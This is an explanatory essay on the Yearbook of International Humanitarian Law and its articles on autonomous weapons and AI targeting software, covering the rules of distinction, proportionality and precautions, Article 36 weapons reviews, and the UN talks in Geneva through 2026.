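# The Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law and its work on autonomous weapons

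## The Yearbook, its editors and the law it covers

The Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law is a peer-reviewed annual that has appeared since 1998. International humanitarian law (IHL), which soldiers and military lawyers more often call the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds both sides, whoever started the fighting, and is separate from the law on whether a state may go to war. At least five of the Yearbook's articles deal with autonomous weapons or military AI, the first by William Boothby in the volume for 2013 and the latest by Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett in the volume for 2024.

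T.M.C. Asser Press in The Hague publishes the Yearbook, and Springer distributes it. The press's page *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law (YIHL)* lists scholars, students, military personnel, diplomats, civil servants and human rights workers among its intended readers. The press belongs to the T.M.C. Asser Instituut, a research institute that the law faculties of the Dutch universities founded in 1965. According to the front matter of Schmitt and Arimatsu's *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (2010), the institute's fields range from public international law to commercial arbitration and sports law.

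Nothing in the Yearbook binds a state. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the writings of leading scholars are only a subsidiary means of determining the law. They carry more weight in this field than that status suggests, because states find it hard to agree on new treaties. In the editorial to Gill, Geiß and colleagues' *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law 2020* (2022), Terry Gill gave this difficulty and new technology as reasons for the spread of expert manuals, which are non-binding restatements of the law by panels of specialists. The same reasoning applies to a journal article, though more weakly, because an article has one or two authors rather than a panel.

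### How a volume is made

Each volume has a theme, for which the editors circulate a call for papers, and they also accept submissions on any IHL question throughout the year. T.M.C. Asser Press' *YIHL Call for Papers* for volume 29, on IHL and courts, sets out the current procedure. Authors had until 19 June 2026 to submit an abstract of up to 500 words with their research questions, their hypotheses, the gap they meant to fill and a provisional structure. The editors were to notify selected authors by 14 July, and papers of up to 10,000 words, including footnotes, were due by 26 October. Papers then go through double-blind peer review. T.M.C. Asser Press' *YIHL Vol. 21 (2018) Call for Papers* had no abstract stage and asked for articles by 1 October.

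A volume's theme is a poor guide to its contents. Gill's last volume had three articles on its theme and three on other subjects, and Krieger, Lieblich and colleagues' *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law, Volume 26, 2023* (2025) had two of each. Klaudia Klonowska's article on AI, for example, was an open submission to a volume about expert manuals.

The Year in Review follows the articles and is a long survey of the year's conflicts, prosecutions and arms control. *Year in Review 2021* (2023) takes up 85 of the volume's about 300 pages.

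The Yearbook used to print Correspondents' Reports, which are country-by-country accounts of state practice such as legislation, court cases and government statements. They matter to lawyers because customary international law develops from what states do and accept as legally required. In the 2009 volume they took up roughly 245 pages, about a third of the whole. The editors later put them online so that readers could search them, and they are now on a website named Asser Nexus. They also cover fewer countries than before. T.M.C. Asser Press' *YIHL Correspondents' Reports Vol. 14, 2011* has entries for the African Union, Algeria, Australia, Belgium, Botswana and Canada, among many others, while T.M.C. Asser Press' *YIHL Correspondents' Reports 2023* has only Italy. A reader who wants to know what armies do with AI will therefore learn more from the Yearbook's articles than from its record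 of state practice.

Each volume is named for the year it covers and comes out later, sometimes by years. The volume for 2001, Fischer and McDonald's *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (2004), has a copyright date three years after its cover year. The volume for 2019 came out faster, in October 2020 according to the catalogue of T.M.C. Asser Press. For volume 27, which covers 2024, the editors set a deadline of 1 November 2024 for finished papers and hoped to publish at the end of 2025, according to T.M.C. Asser Press' *YIHL Vol. 27 (2024)*. A blog notice, *New Volume* (2026), reported on 8 April 2026 that the volume was out, seventeen months after the deadline. Such a delay hardly matters for an article on sieges, but the systems discussed in an article on targeting software can change before anyone reads it, even if the legal argument may well still hold.

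### Editors and boards

Avril McDonald, an Irish journalist who became a lawyer, had the idea for the Yearbook. She wrote daily summaries of the Tadić case, the first at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and moved to the Asser Institute in 1997. Tim McCormack and Sasha Radin, in an obituary in the 2009 volume, credit her with nearly everything, including the Year in Review, the network of correspondents, the recruitment of the boards and the two-toned green cover. She persuaded the institute to pay for the project and was its managing editor for ten years. She died in April 2010, at 44.

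Horst Fischer, of Leiden and Bochum, was general editor of the volume for 2001. McCormack, of the University of Melbourne, had succeeded him by the volume for 2007 (McCormack and Kleffner's *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, 2009) and also edited the volume for 2008, again with Kleffner. Michael Schmitt, then at Durham University, followed with volumes 12 and 13 (the latter is Schmitt and Arimatsu's *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, 2011). Gill, a professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam and the Netherlands Defence Academy, was general editor from 2012 to 2021. Heike Krieger, of the Free University of Berlin, took over with volume 24.

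A Board of Advisors supports the editors. In Gill's last volume it included Paul Ducheine, a Dutch brigadier general and professor, and Kenneth Watkin, a retired brigadier general and former Judge Advocate General of Canada, the head of its military legal service. Cordula Droege and Jelena Pejic came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that visits prisoners of war and promotes respect for IHL. Most of the rest were academics. A second, more honorary body, the Board of Recommendation, had Princess Margriet of the Netherlands, several international judges and the former general editors Fischer, McCormack and Schmitt.

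Some of the people who have written on AI for the Yearbook have other ties to it. Boothby was on the Board of Advisors for the 2014, 2018 and 2020 volumes. Dorsey was editorial assistant for the 2014 volume and co-wrote its Year in Review, and Klonowska co-wrote the Year in Review for the volume that carries her own article. Five articles from a fairly small group are not a representative sample of the views of IHL lawyers worldwide, though blind review gives some protection against favouritism, and knowing the editors does not make anyone's reasoning wrong.

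According to a disclaimer in the front matter, the views expressed in the Yearbook are not necessarily those of the editors, the boards or their institutions. The Yearbook has no official position on autonomous weapons, so Boothby's statements in it are evidence only of Boothby's own views.

### Did the handover of 2021 change its direction?

The Yearbook's annual themes are the best evidence of what its editors consider important, and they are subjects that military lawyers deal with in their daily work. The 2014 volume, *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (2016), edited by Gill, looked back over the century of warfare since 1914. *New volume of Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (Fortin, 2017) described a volume on armed groups. Volume 21 covered weapons law, and volume 23 covered expert manuals.

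Krieger's themes are more abstract. Krieger, Kalmanovitz and colleagues' *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law, Volume 24, 2021* (2023) used the idea of "culture" to question whether IHL is as universal as its lawyers tend to think. Krieger, Lieblich and colleagues' *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law, Volume 25, 2022* (2023) covered the borders between IHL and fields such as investment law and environmental law. Volume 26 was on humanitarian actors, and volume 27 was on IHL "under pressure" in Gaza and Ukraine. The Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law (2025) announced on its Bluesky feed that the theme of volume 28 would be facts in IHL. Volume 29 will be on courts.

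Only one of these ten themes, the one for 2018, is weapons law. The 2014 volume also had a part on weaponry, with one chapter on chemical weapons and another on nuclear and radiological weapons.

The Yearbook has arguably turned towards theory. Its publisher began to describe it as a place for stepping back from doctrine as well as practising it, and volume 24 had a symposium on *Humane*, Samuel Moyn's book on how the United States "abandoned peace and reinvented war". In the call for volume 29, the editors welcome work that is "doctrinal, normative, or critical". Doctrinal work is about what the existing rules require, normative work is about what they ought to require, and critical work is about whose interests they serve and what they obscure.

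But the break is less sharp than it looks from the list of themes. In 2018, with Gill in charge, the editors had already invited ethical, philosophical and political-science papers alongside legal ones. In his final editorial, Gill asked how much authority expert manuals deserve and whether their methods are impartial, so he does not seem to have taken doctrine on trust. Krieger had already worked on the Yearbook, as a managing editor of the 2014 volume and an editor of the 2018 and 2020 volumes. Her own volumes still carry plenty of ordinary doctrinal work. Volume 26 has an article on whether police may use toxic chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and volume 27 opens with a piece by Zoi Lafazani on whether a lawful siege of a populated area is possible.

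The handover shifted the Yearbook's emphasis toward theory. Gill's team included some, but Krieger's builds whole volumes around it. The way the editors present AI changed similarly. In 2018 they listed autonomous weapons among "technical developments", next to drones and cyberspace. In 2024 they listed AI in targeting among the controversies that strain the rules themselves. The change of editors may explain very little of this second shift, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza came in between.

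### The rules, applied to one truck

The Yearbook's articles on AI repeatedly discuss the same few rules. The main written source of these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The core rules on attacks are also customary law, so they bind even states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel.

Suppose a pickup truck is parked on a street of family houses, and a military unit believes an armed group uses it to carry rockets.

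*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A truck is not a military objective by nature, but it becomes one if its location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck carrying rockets meets this test. If it carried rockets last week but carries furniture today, an attacking unit needs evidence that the armed group intends to use it for rockets again. If there is doubt about who a person beside the truck is, that person counts as a civilian.

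Suppose the rockets are there and a family of five is at home a few metres away. The rule of *proportionality* now applies. It bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The treaty gives no ratio, and there is no common unit for weighing five lives against a truckload of rockets. Stopping forty rockets about to hit a town justifies more risk to civilians than destroying an empty truck waiting for repair. The test depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available before the strike, so the number of people killed does not settle whether the attack was proportionate.

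*Precautions in attack* are the duties to take constant care, verify targets and choose means that avoid or reduce civilian harm. The unit must do what is feasible to confirm that this is the right truck. It must consider using a smaller warhead or striking at another hour, and call off the strike if children come out to play beside the truck. These duties apply independently of proportionality. Even if the deaths of the family would not be excessive, the commander may not accept them when the truck is about to drive onto an empty road and waiting would bring no military disadvantage.

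Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, wrote in the 2014 volume, edited by Gill, that fighting which destroys homes in populated areas rarely complies with all three rules. He acknowledged that drones can harm fewer civilians than large-scale bombardment, but added that new technology may force lawyers to reinterpret or even adapt the law.

All of this concerns a single attack, but Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must then determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. In the truck example, the state should have reviewed the missile years before anyone aimed it at the street. The article is one sentence long. It creates no international body to check the reviews, and it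 does not tell states how to test a weapon or oblige them to publish the result. It also leaves "weapon", "means" and "method" undefined, which causes trouble when a state has to review a computer program rather than a missile.

### Two kinds of system

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Over our street, it might be a munition that circles for an hour looking for rocket carriers. Its sensors pick up the truck, its software classifies it, and the munition dives. A person made the last decision at launch, before anybody knew which truck it would hit or who would be standing next to it. Such a weapon does not need AI. A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles in automatic mode fits the definition, though it works at sea against targets that are hard to confuse with other objects.

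An *AI decision-support system* is software that analyses data and advises people on military decisions, such as whom or what to attack, but does not carry out the attack. In this version, a program goes through drone footage and intercepted calls, marks the truck as a probable rocket carrier and perhaps estimates how many people are in the houses. An officer decides to attack, and a pilot fires an ordinary missile.

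The circling munition and the advisory program can share the same recognition software, with the same errors. They differ in whether a person acts between the machine's output and the explosion. A commander using the munition has to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions in advance, for a whole area and a whole hour, while an officer using the program can judge them for a particular truck at a particular moment, and can refuse the strike. The value of this check depends on the officer's time and information. If the officer approves every marked truck within seconds, the program is still by definition a decision-support system, but the check gives the family next door very little protection.

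## 2013 to 2018: whether autonomous weapons can obey the law of war

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt, who had recently edited the Yearbook, responded within three months with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). It opens with a line from Seneca saying that a sword kills nobody and is only a tool in a killer's hands. Many military lawyers likewise thought that the law binds people, whatever weapons they use. In *Out of the Loop*, a longer article written with Jeffrey Thurnher, Schmitt called the report scathing but credited it with starting an important debate.

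### Boothby and the proposed ban

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer who sat on the Yearbook's Board of Advisors for several later volumes, joined this exchange in the volume for 2013. According to its abstract, Boothby's *Autonomous Attack* (2015) distinguishes autonomy from automation, then applies weapons law and targeting law to both. Weapons law concerns the weapon itself, which is unlawful everywhere if, for example, nobody can aim it at a specific military objective. Boothby thinks the harder problems arise under targeting law, which concerns the particular attack.

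A munition that circles over a street looking for a rocket carrier has an ordinary warhead and sensors that can find a truck, so it may well be lawful under weapons law. But the rules on precautions require judgements about the attack, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people rather than munitions. If the last person to decide anything did so an hour before the explosion, someone has to work out which duties that person had and whether anyone can perform them so early.

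By 2016 Boothby had a partial answer, which Joshua Hughes, then a doctoral candidate at Lancaster University, reports in *The Law of Armed Conflict Issues Created by Programming Automatic Target Recognition* (2019). The duties would extend to the people who evaluate the intelligence, those who choose the search area and the targets, and those who enter this information into the system. People would then be responsible for most of the precautions. But this works badly for the duty to call off an attack when circumstances change, because none of these people is watching if children come out to play beside the truck.

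Boothby also considers whether a comprehensive ban is appropriate "at the present stage of technological development". The abstract does not give his answer, but he asks how the rules "can sensibly be applied" to machines, which suggests he is trying to make existing law work. His wording also makes the case for a ban depend on the state of the technology. But Human Rights Watch also objected that nobody would answer for unlawful deaths, and better sensors would not resolve that objection.

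### Brenneke's case against the weapons

The 2018 volume had two articles on the subject. The broader one was *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, by the German lawyer Matthias Brenneke. He defined these weapons as platforms that use AI to perform military tasks and make the related decisions on their own, and wrote that nobody had yet developed the technology. His definition excludes automatic defences such as Phalanx and Aegis, so his verdict applies to more advanced weapons. Peretko's *The Act of Killing* traces automatic defences of this kind back at least to the 1980s.

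Brenneke thinks research looks most promising on distinction. Tanks have known shapes, and medical vehicles carry emblems and can transmit signals. People are much harder to classify, because whether civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities depends on what they are doing and why. Fighters also gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Toscano had suggested that sensors could measure body temperature and heart rate. Brenneke replies that this would help but not solve the problem, and he doubts that it was achievable at the time.

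Anyone whose status is in doubt must also be treated as a civilian. Recognition software typically produces a score, such as 0.83, so somebody has to choose the score at which a person's status is no longer in doubt, and the treaty doesn't specify one. Soldiers have no numerical threshold either, but they don't have to set one in advance and apply it in every situation.

Brenneke's case is strongest on proportionality. He considers expected civilian harm fairly objective, and armies already used software to estimate it. But he calls military advantage "too complex and subjective", because the value of destroying a truck depends on the rest of the battle. Lawyers do not agree on whether the safety of the attacker's own troops counts as an advantage, so a programmer has no settled rule to encode. Someone must also decide whether the harm is excessive, and the Oxford dictionary definition Brenneke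 cites, "more than is necessary, normal, or desirable", does not help. He concludes that a machine could not comply with the rule at the time because its wording is open and it depends on moral standards.

A commander could avoid part of this problem by setting a limit before launch, such as forbidding the munition to dive if its sensors detect more than two people within thirty metres. A human would then make the moral judgement, but about trucks in general rather than this particular truck. A cautious limit would keep many attacks lawful but make the weapon useless in many places where armies want it.

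Like Boothby, Brenneke has difficulty with precautions because Article 57 partly addresses human beings. He also discusses the Martens clause, which opponents of autonomous weapons rely on. This passage in the Protocol keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Schmitt answers that the clause fills gaps, and that the treaty rules on weapons and attacks leave no gap for autonomous weapons.

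Brenneke concludes that lethal autonomous weapons are incompatible with IHL now and for the foreseeable future, and that humans must therefore stay "in or on the loop". A person *in the loop* has to approve each attack. For example, the munition finds a truck, sends the operator a picture and waits for approval. A person *on the loop* supervises and can stop an attack. In this case, the munition might alert the operator that it will dive in ten seconds and then do so unless stopped, which leaves little time to check for civilians nearby. Brenneke cites Herbach, who took a stricter view and accepted only weapons with a person in the loop, because supervision does not always guarantee enough human action.

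Brenneke's phrase makes the two options sound more alike than they are. A weapon is by definition not autonomous if a person approves every attack, so only the option of a human on the loop allows the use of autonomous weapons.

### Does it depend on where the weapon is used?

Schmitt had already given the main reply in 2013. Some battlefields contain no civilians, so a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may still be lawful in an empty desert or far out at sea. If nobody expects civilian harm, there is nothing to weigh against the military advantage, and the weapon does not have to make the judgement that Brenneke says is beyond it.

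This seems right, so Brenneke's conclusion is too broad. He shows that certain uses near civilians are unlawful, but not that the weapons are unlawful everywhere. Foy, whom he also cites, doubted that such empty battlefields are realistic. That is a fair worry about how often the reply applies, but it does not refute the legal point.

The reply also puts a heavy burden on whoever sets the limits. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies over an area and attacks radar sites. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that using it lawfully requires very cautious programming and good intelligence about the area before launch. Even then, the post questions whether there is much room for lawful use in practice, since radars also serve civilian purposes. Brenneke cites two kinds of limit that Homayounnejad had proposed. Armies could restrict such weapons to strict target parameters,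 and could let a system learn only between missions, when people can check the result.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, goes further and argues that critics misread the principle of distinction. The rule does not require that attackers never hit a civilian by mistake, a standard human soldiers could not meet. But attackers must still verify their targets, so it matters a great deal how often the software is wrong and whether they know how often.

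### What "meaningful human control" means

Brenneke sums up his requirement as "(meaningful human) control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, had promoted the phrase, and it caught on partly because states could support it without agreeing on what it meant. Under a strict reading, someone with enough time and information must judge each attack, while under a looser one people need only choose the target type, the area and the duration.

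In his doctoral thesis, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, Hughes (2020) defends a version of the looser reading. He describes four layers of control: politicians decide whether to fight with autonomous weapons, reviewers approve them, developers settle how the weapons recognise targets, and commanders decide how to use them in an attack. He argues that if the people in each layer apply the law properly, any freedom the machine still has is lawful. He concludes that existing law is sufficient in most cases. He also holds that machines will never be able to make the qualitative judgements that several rules require, so people have to make them.

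Hua (2020) argues in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that human control may be unnecessary for systems that learn from data, and may even make compliance with IHL worse. This could be true of some tasks, such as telling one type of vehicle from another in poor light. It is less plausible for proportionality, because there is no agreed right answer to score the machine against.

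### How target recognition works, and how it errs

Hughes's Yearbook article is narrower than Brenneke's and has aged better in some respects. It is about automatic target recognition built with deep learning, which is software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data.

Suppose engineers want software that finds tanks. They collect many thousands of images, and people label each one "tank" or "not a tank". The program treats each image as a grid of numbers and passes these numbers through many layers of simple calculations, each with adjustable settings called weights, to produce a score for "tank". At first the scores are useless. After each batch of images, a procedure compares the scores with the labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the scores fit the labels, and the engineers test the program on new images.

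The program learns whatever patterns separate the two sets of pictures, without being told that a tank has a turret and tracks. If most of the tanks stood on sand, sand may raise the score. Hughes notes that algorithms quite often pick up the wrong characteristics, and that a program can also fit its training images so closely that it recognises little else. A program with either fault can appear to work until the army moves to a different country.

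Hughes's complaint about context would hold even for a program that never misidentified an object. A truck full of rockets and a truck full of furniture may look identical from above. A tank is a military objective, but its crew may be surrendering. He adds that deep learning works poorly for abstract concepts such as justice or military advantage, which have no characteristic appearance.

Software with high overall accuracy can also be wrong in most of its alerts. In an invented example, not taken from the articles, a drone scans 1,000 objects, 10 of which are tanks. Its software finds 95% of the tanks and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. On average, it flags 9.5 tanks (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 other objects (0.02 × 990). Only 9.5 of about 29 alerts, or 32%, are for tanks, although the software classifies 98% of the objects correctly.

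If a force uses the same software against an armoured column, where 500 of the 1,000 objects are tanks, it flags 475 tanks and 10 other objects, so 98% of its alerts are right. This dependence on the mix of objects supports the argument that lawfulness depends on the setting. It also means that a test result from one place is a poor guide to how the software will perform in another.

Hughes found nothing in the official commentary on the Protocol or in the case law on how much confidence an attacker needs under the ban on attacks not directed at a specific military objective. A weapon that attacked on every alert in the first example would hit something other than a tank two times out of three, and it is hard to imagine a court accepting that as feasible verification. The law is vague on whether a share between one third and 98% would be high enough.

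The last problem is tracing a decision. A trained network may have millions of weights, and no single weight represents "turret". An engineer can list every calculation that led to an alert and still be unable to give a reason that a commander could assess. Hughes argues that this makes it harder for operators, commanders and weapons reviewers to fulfil their legal duties. He cites Ford, who compares a commander who cannot control an autonomous system to one who lets drunk or unstable soldiers operate. Hughes accepts that such software could comply with the targeting rules in very narrow circumstances. Otherwise, he would keep it out of fully autonomous weapons until it can take context into account and people can explain its decisions.

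Human brains are opaque too, but an investigator can question a soldier, compare the answers with other evidence and put the soldier on trial. The better comparison may be with guide dogs or blood tests, which people trust because they have a long record under known conditions. People could come to trust deep learning in the same way without being able to explain it, but only if the conditions stay the same, which they seldom do in war.

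### What has changed since 2018

Some of this is now out of date. Hughes thought that the methods for moving a program from one environment to another worked only with simple data, but developers now routinely adapt large, already trained models to new tasks. General-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 can describe what people in a picture are doing and answer follow-up questions about it, so deep learning can now handle some context. These models can also give reasons for their answers, although a stated reason may not match the computation that produced the answer. The software aboard a small munition may be far simpler, and a camera cannot capture much of the context that the law requires, such as what an armed group plans to do with an empty truck tomorrow.

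Brenneke's statement that the weapons did not exist is also out of date. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as now arriving on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. But Stop Killer Robots is a campaign group, and the label is often used loosely. Deen (2026), for instance, in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, treats drones in general as the main example, though a drone that a pilot steers onto its target is not an autonomous weapon.

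Technical progress weakens Brenneke's claims about what machines can recognise. It does not affect the point that Article 57 gives duties to people, or settle who may decide that a family's death is not excessive.

### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) traces the current Group of Governmental Experts to the treaty's Fifth Review Conference in 2016. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

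According to Brenneke's notes, many states supported human control in 2018, while Russia accepted it in principle but wanted each state to set its own standard, and the United States was rather critical. In 2026, Russia and the United States were the main obstacle.

Support for a treaty had grown in the meantime. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text, and 156 states backed a UN resolution that urged the CCW to complete the text "with a view to future negotiation". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which covers talks on the draft before the March 2026 session, records one delegation's view that states should prohibit systems that do not allow for meaningful human control. The draft instead used the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's chair says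 in a United Nations transcript that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The Seventh Review Conference met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to move towards a legally binding instrument, and the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an ICRC statement made during the conference, still used the phrase "meaningful human control".

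*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. At about two on Saturday morning the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both expressions had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

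That instrument may be binding or optional, and the experts are to report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise describes a watered-down agreement.

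Løvold, an open critic of the result, complains that it gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules, which every party already had. The majority lost a mandate to negotiate, which would have made the veto more embarrassing to use. The Yearbook's readers will learn of this late, because the Year in Review for 2026 belongs to volume 29.

Hughes had argued in his thesis that lawyers should make the most of existing law because the chances of agreeing on new law were remote, and so far he has been right. Løvold thinks that states that want a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. They could do so without Russian or American consent, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

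## 2021 to 2025: whether software that advises on targets needs legal review

The Geneva talks are about weapons that attack without a further human decision. A program that ranks targets but leaves the decision to an officer is outside their scope, however much the officer depends on it. In the Yearbook's volume for 2020, Klaudia Klonowska asked whether such a program is also exempt from Article 36, the treaty duty to legally review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them.

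Klonowska was then a researcher at the Asser Institute. Her *Article 36* (2022) first came out as a research paper in April 2021, according to the institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021). The paper is part of DILEMA (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence), an Asser Institute project funded by the Dutch Research Council. The podcast Law and the Future of War lists other DILEMA work on criminal and state responsibility for autonomous weapons and on translating legal duties into code. Klonowska told Cakmak (2025), in *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare are not matched*, that she began her doctoral research on autonomous weapons and turned to decision-support systems after joining the project.

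### What counts as a means of warfare

In a shorter version of her argument on an ICRC blog, Klonowska writes that the drafters of Additional Protocol I deliberately left these three terms undefined so that states could not avoid a review by inventing a new kind of tool. As a result, it is unclear where the duty to review ends. The Netherlands and Switzerland acknowledged in 2017 that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, "is up for debate".

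She therefore looks at how states have understood the words. "Weapon" is the easiest. National definitions mostly cover objects meant to injure people or damage things directly, which excludes a ranking program. "Means" and "methods" have two competing readings. In the older one, "means" refers to a weapon's design and "methods" to how soldiers are expected to use it, so software without a weapon is still excluded. The newer reading owes much to a 2003 article by Justin McClelland, who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces. He counted non-weapon equipment as a means of warfare if it has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force, as mine-clearing vehicles do.

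Cyber operations broadened the term further. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert manual on cyber operations, has a rule on reviewing cyber means of warfare, and Klonowska reports that many states now carry out such reviews. Malicious code may do its damage only at the end of a chain of effects, for instance by switching off a pump so that a plant floods. The term does not cover spying that only collects information. A program that ranks targets is more like malicious code than spying, because it turns information into a proposal to attack, and an officer is one link in its chain of effects.

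The analogy is good, but there is little evidence of what states think. McClelland's definition comes from one officer's article, and experts rather than states wrote the Tallinn Manual. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that over 170 states are party to the Protocol and cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons at all.

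### Four criteria and two programs

Klonowska proposes that states review any item that meets all four of these criteria: it poses a challenge to the application of IHL, is integral to military decision-making, has a significant impact on operations, and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. The blog post words some of the criteria differently, which sometimes changes whether an item would need review.

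In a hypothetical example, one program reads drone footage and phone records and ranks possible targets, so that officers start at the top of the list. Another program schedules the trucks that bring fuel, food and shells to the front.

The ranking program clearly makes IHL harder to apply, because a civilian whose phone use resembles a fighter's may be ranked near the top. Less obviously, the truck scheduler also raises a legal question if it parks trucks full of shells overnight in a crowded town. Those trucks are military objectives, and Article 58 of the Protocol requires states to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

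The ranking program is integral to military decisions if officers work from its list, but not if the army only runs it in the background and compares its results with those of human analysts. Klonowska gives a similar example, face recognition software that tends to misidentify some women. An army might run it alongside operations to improve it, but making it an integral part of targeting would be highly problematic. The scheduler is integral to decisions about supply. That may be enough under the wording in the Yearbook, but in the blog post Klonowska has critical decisions in mind, such as those on targeting.

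Both programs have a significant impact on operations, because an officer with time for only twenty names will never look at the two-hundredth, and an army cannot move without fuel. The test in the blog post is instead whether an item processes information into something people can act on, as target recognition software does, or only displays it, as a video feed does. Both programs also pass this test, because people can act on a timetable.

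The remaining criterion is critical offensive capabilities. Software that ranks targets meets it, since ranking targets is plainly part of attacking them. The scheduler doesn't meet it, because it supports retreats and field kitchens as well as offensives and doesn't help anyone choose or hit a target. The army may therefore put the scheduler into service without a review.

These results are sensible, but the scheduler escapes review largely because of the word "critical", and a lawyer could argue that fuel is critical to an offensive. Asking whether an item challenges the law is also somewhat circular, since the purpose of a review is to find that out. This is tolerable if a quick look is enough to decide whether a full review is necessary. Klonowska seems to relax the requirement in the blog post, where even items that can fully comply with the law go on to the next question.

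She also wants lawyers to stop calling the procedure a "weapons review" and to treat Article 36 as covering "technologies of warfare", a phrase the ICRC also uses. Her reason is what she calls the co-production of hostilities, in which people and software together bring about an attack that would not have happened in the same way without the software. If an officer approves a name on a list the software produced, the officer makes the decision but was looking at that name because of the software. The phrase would also cover drugs or implants that enhance soldiers' abilities. It is looser than her own criteria, though, because in ordinary English it would include software that schedules trucks. The phrase is useful for arguing against too narrow a reading of Article 36, but lawyers would still need her criteria to decide what the article covers.

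### Objections and replies

In Article 36, states agreed in 1977 to review means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, and these words should cover something that "weapon" does not. A sceptic can reply that the article does not contain the word "technologies" and that these states did not agree to review databases. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls on the weaponization of AI, treats target recognition software as a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre. According to *AWS and AI-enabled decision support systems in military targeting* (2025), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the ICRC goes further. It regards decision-support software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how people use weapons as a method. For targeting software, Klonowska's argument is stronger than the sceptic's. Yet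 four years after her paper first appeared, SIPRI found that states and experts had still not addressed the question systematically.

Her criteria are also vague. "Integral", "significant" and "critical" are all matters of degree, so a defence ministry that wants to skip a review can use them to justify doing so. International humanitarian law tolerates some vagueness, since it bans "excessive" harm without setting a number, but a simpler test exists. Both Klonowska and Buchan quote an earlier SIPRI report, under which a surveillance system needs review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". This test sorts the two invented programs in the same way as the four criteria. It also has hard cases. For example, Buchan does not count software that maps terrain as a means of warfare, but planners may well use a map to see how close houses are to a target.

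States may refuse to review such software. The United States, which never joined Additional Protocol I, denies that Article 36 is customary law. Its policy is to review weapons and weapon systems, and a program that ranks targets on a headquarters computer would probably be neither. Buchan's partial answer is Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the United States and obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. In his view, a state cannot fulfil this duty without a legal review before it fields a new weapon, means or method. But the duty is narrower than Article 36, which applies as soon as a state studies a technology and also covers other law, such as human rights law. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance with either, because governments usually keep their reviews secret.

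The most serious difficulty is that software changes after the review. Engineers may retrain a ranking program every week, whereas a missile may keep the same design for years. Buchan thinks a state must repeat the review only after a material change, such as when engineers modify a program that defends the state's own networks so that it can also attack the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review. Australia, by contrast, intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service.

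Retraining falls between Buchan's two examples. The program still does the same job, but the new data changes who is at the top of the list. If the share of civilians among the top hundred names rose from 2% to 10%, that would be a material change, but nobody would notice it without a new test. A reviewer could approve the program on condition that engineers test it after every update. Buchan already allows for conditional approval, for example for an armed vehicle that can reliably tell combatants from civilians only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather.

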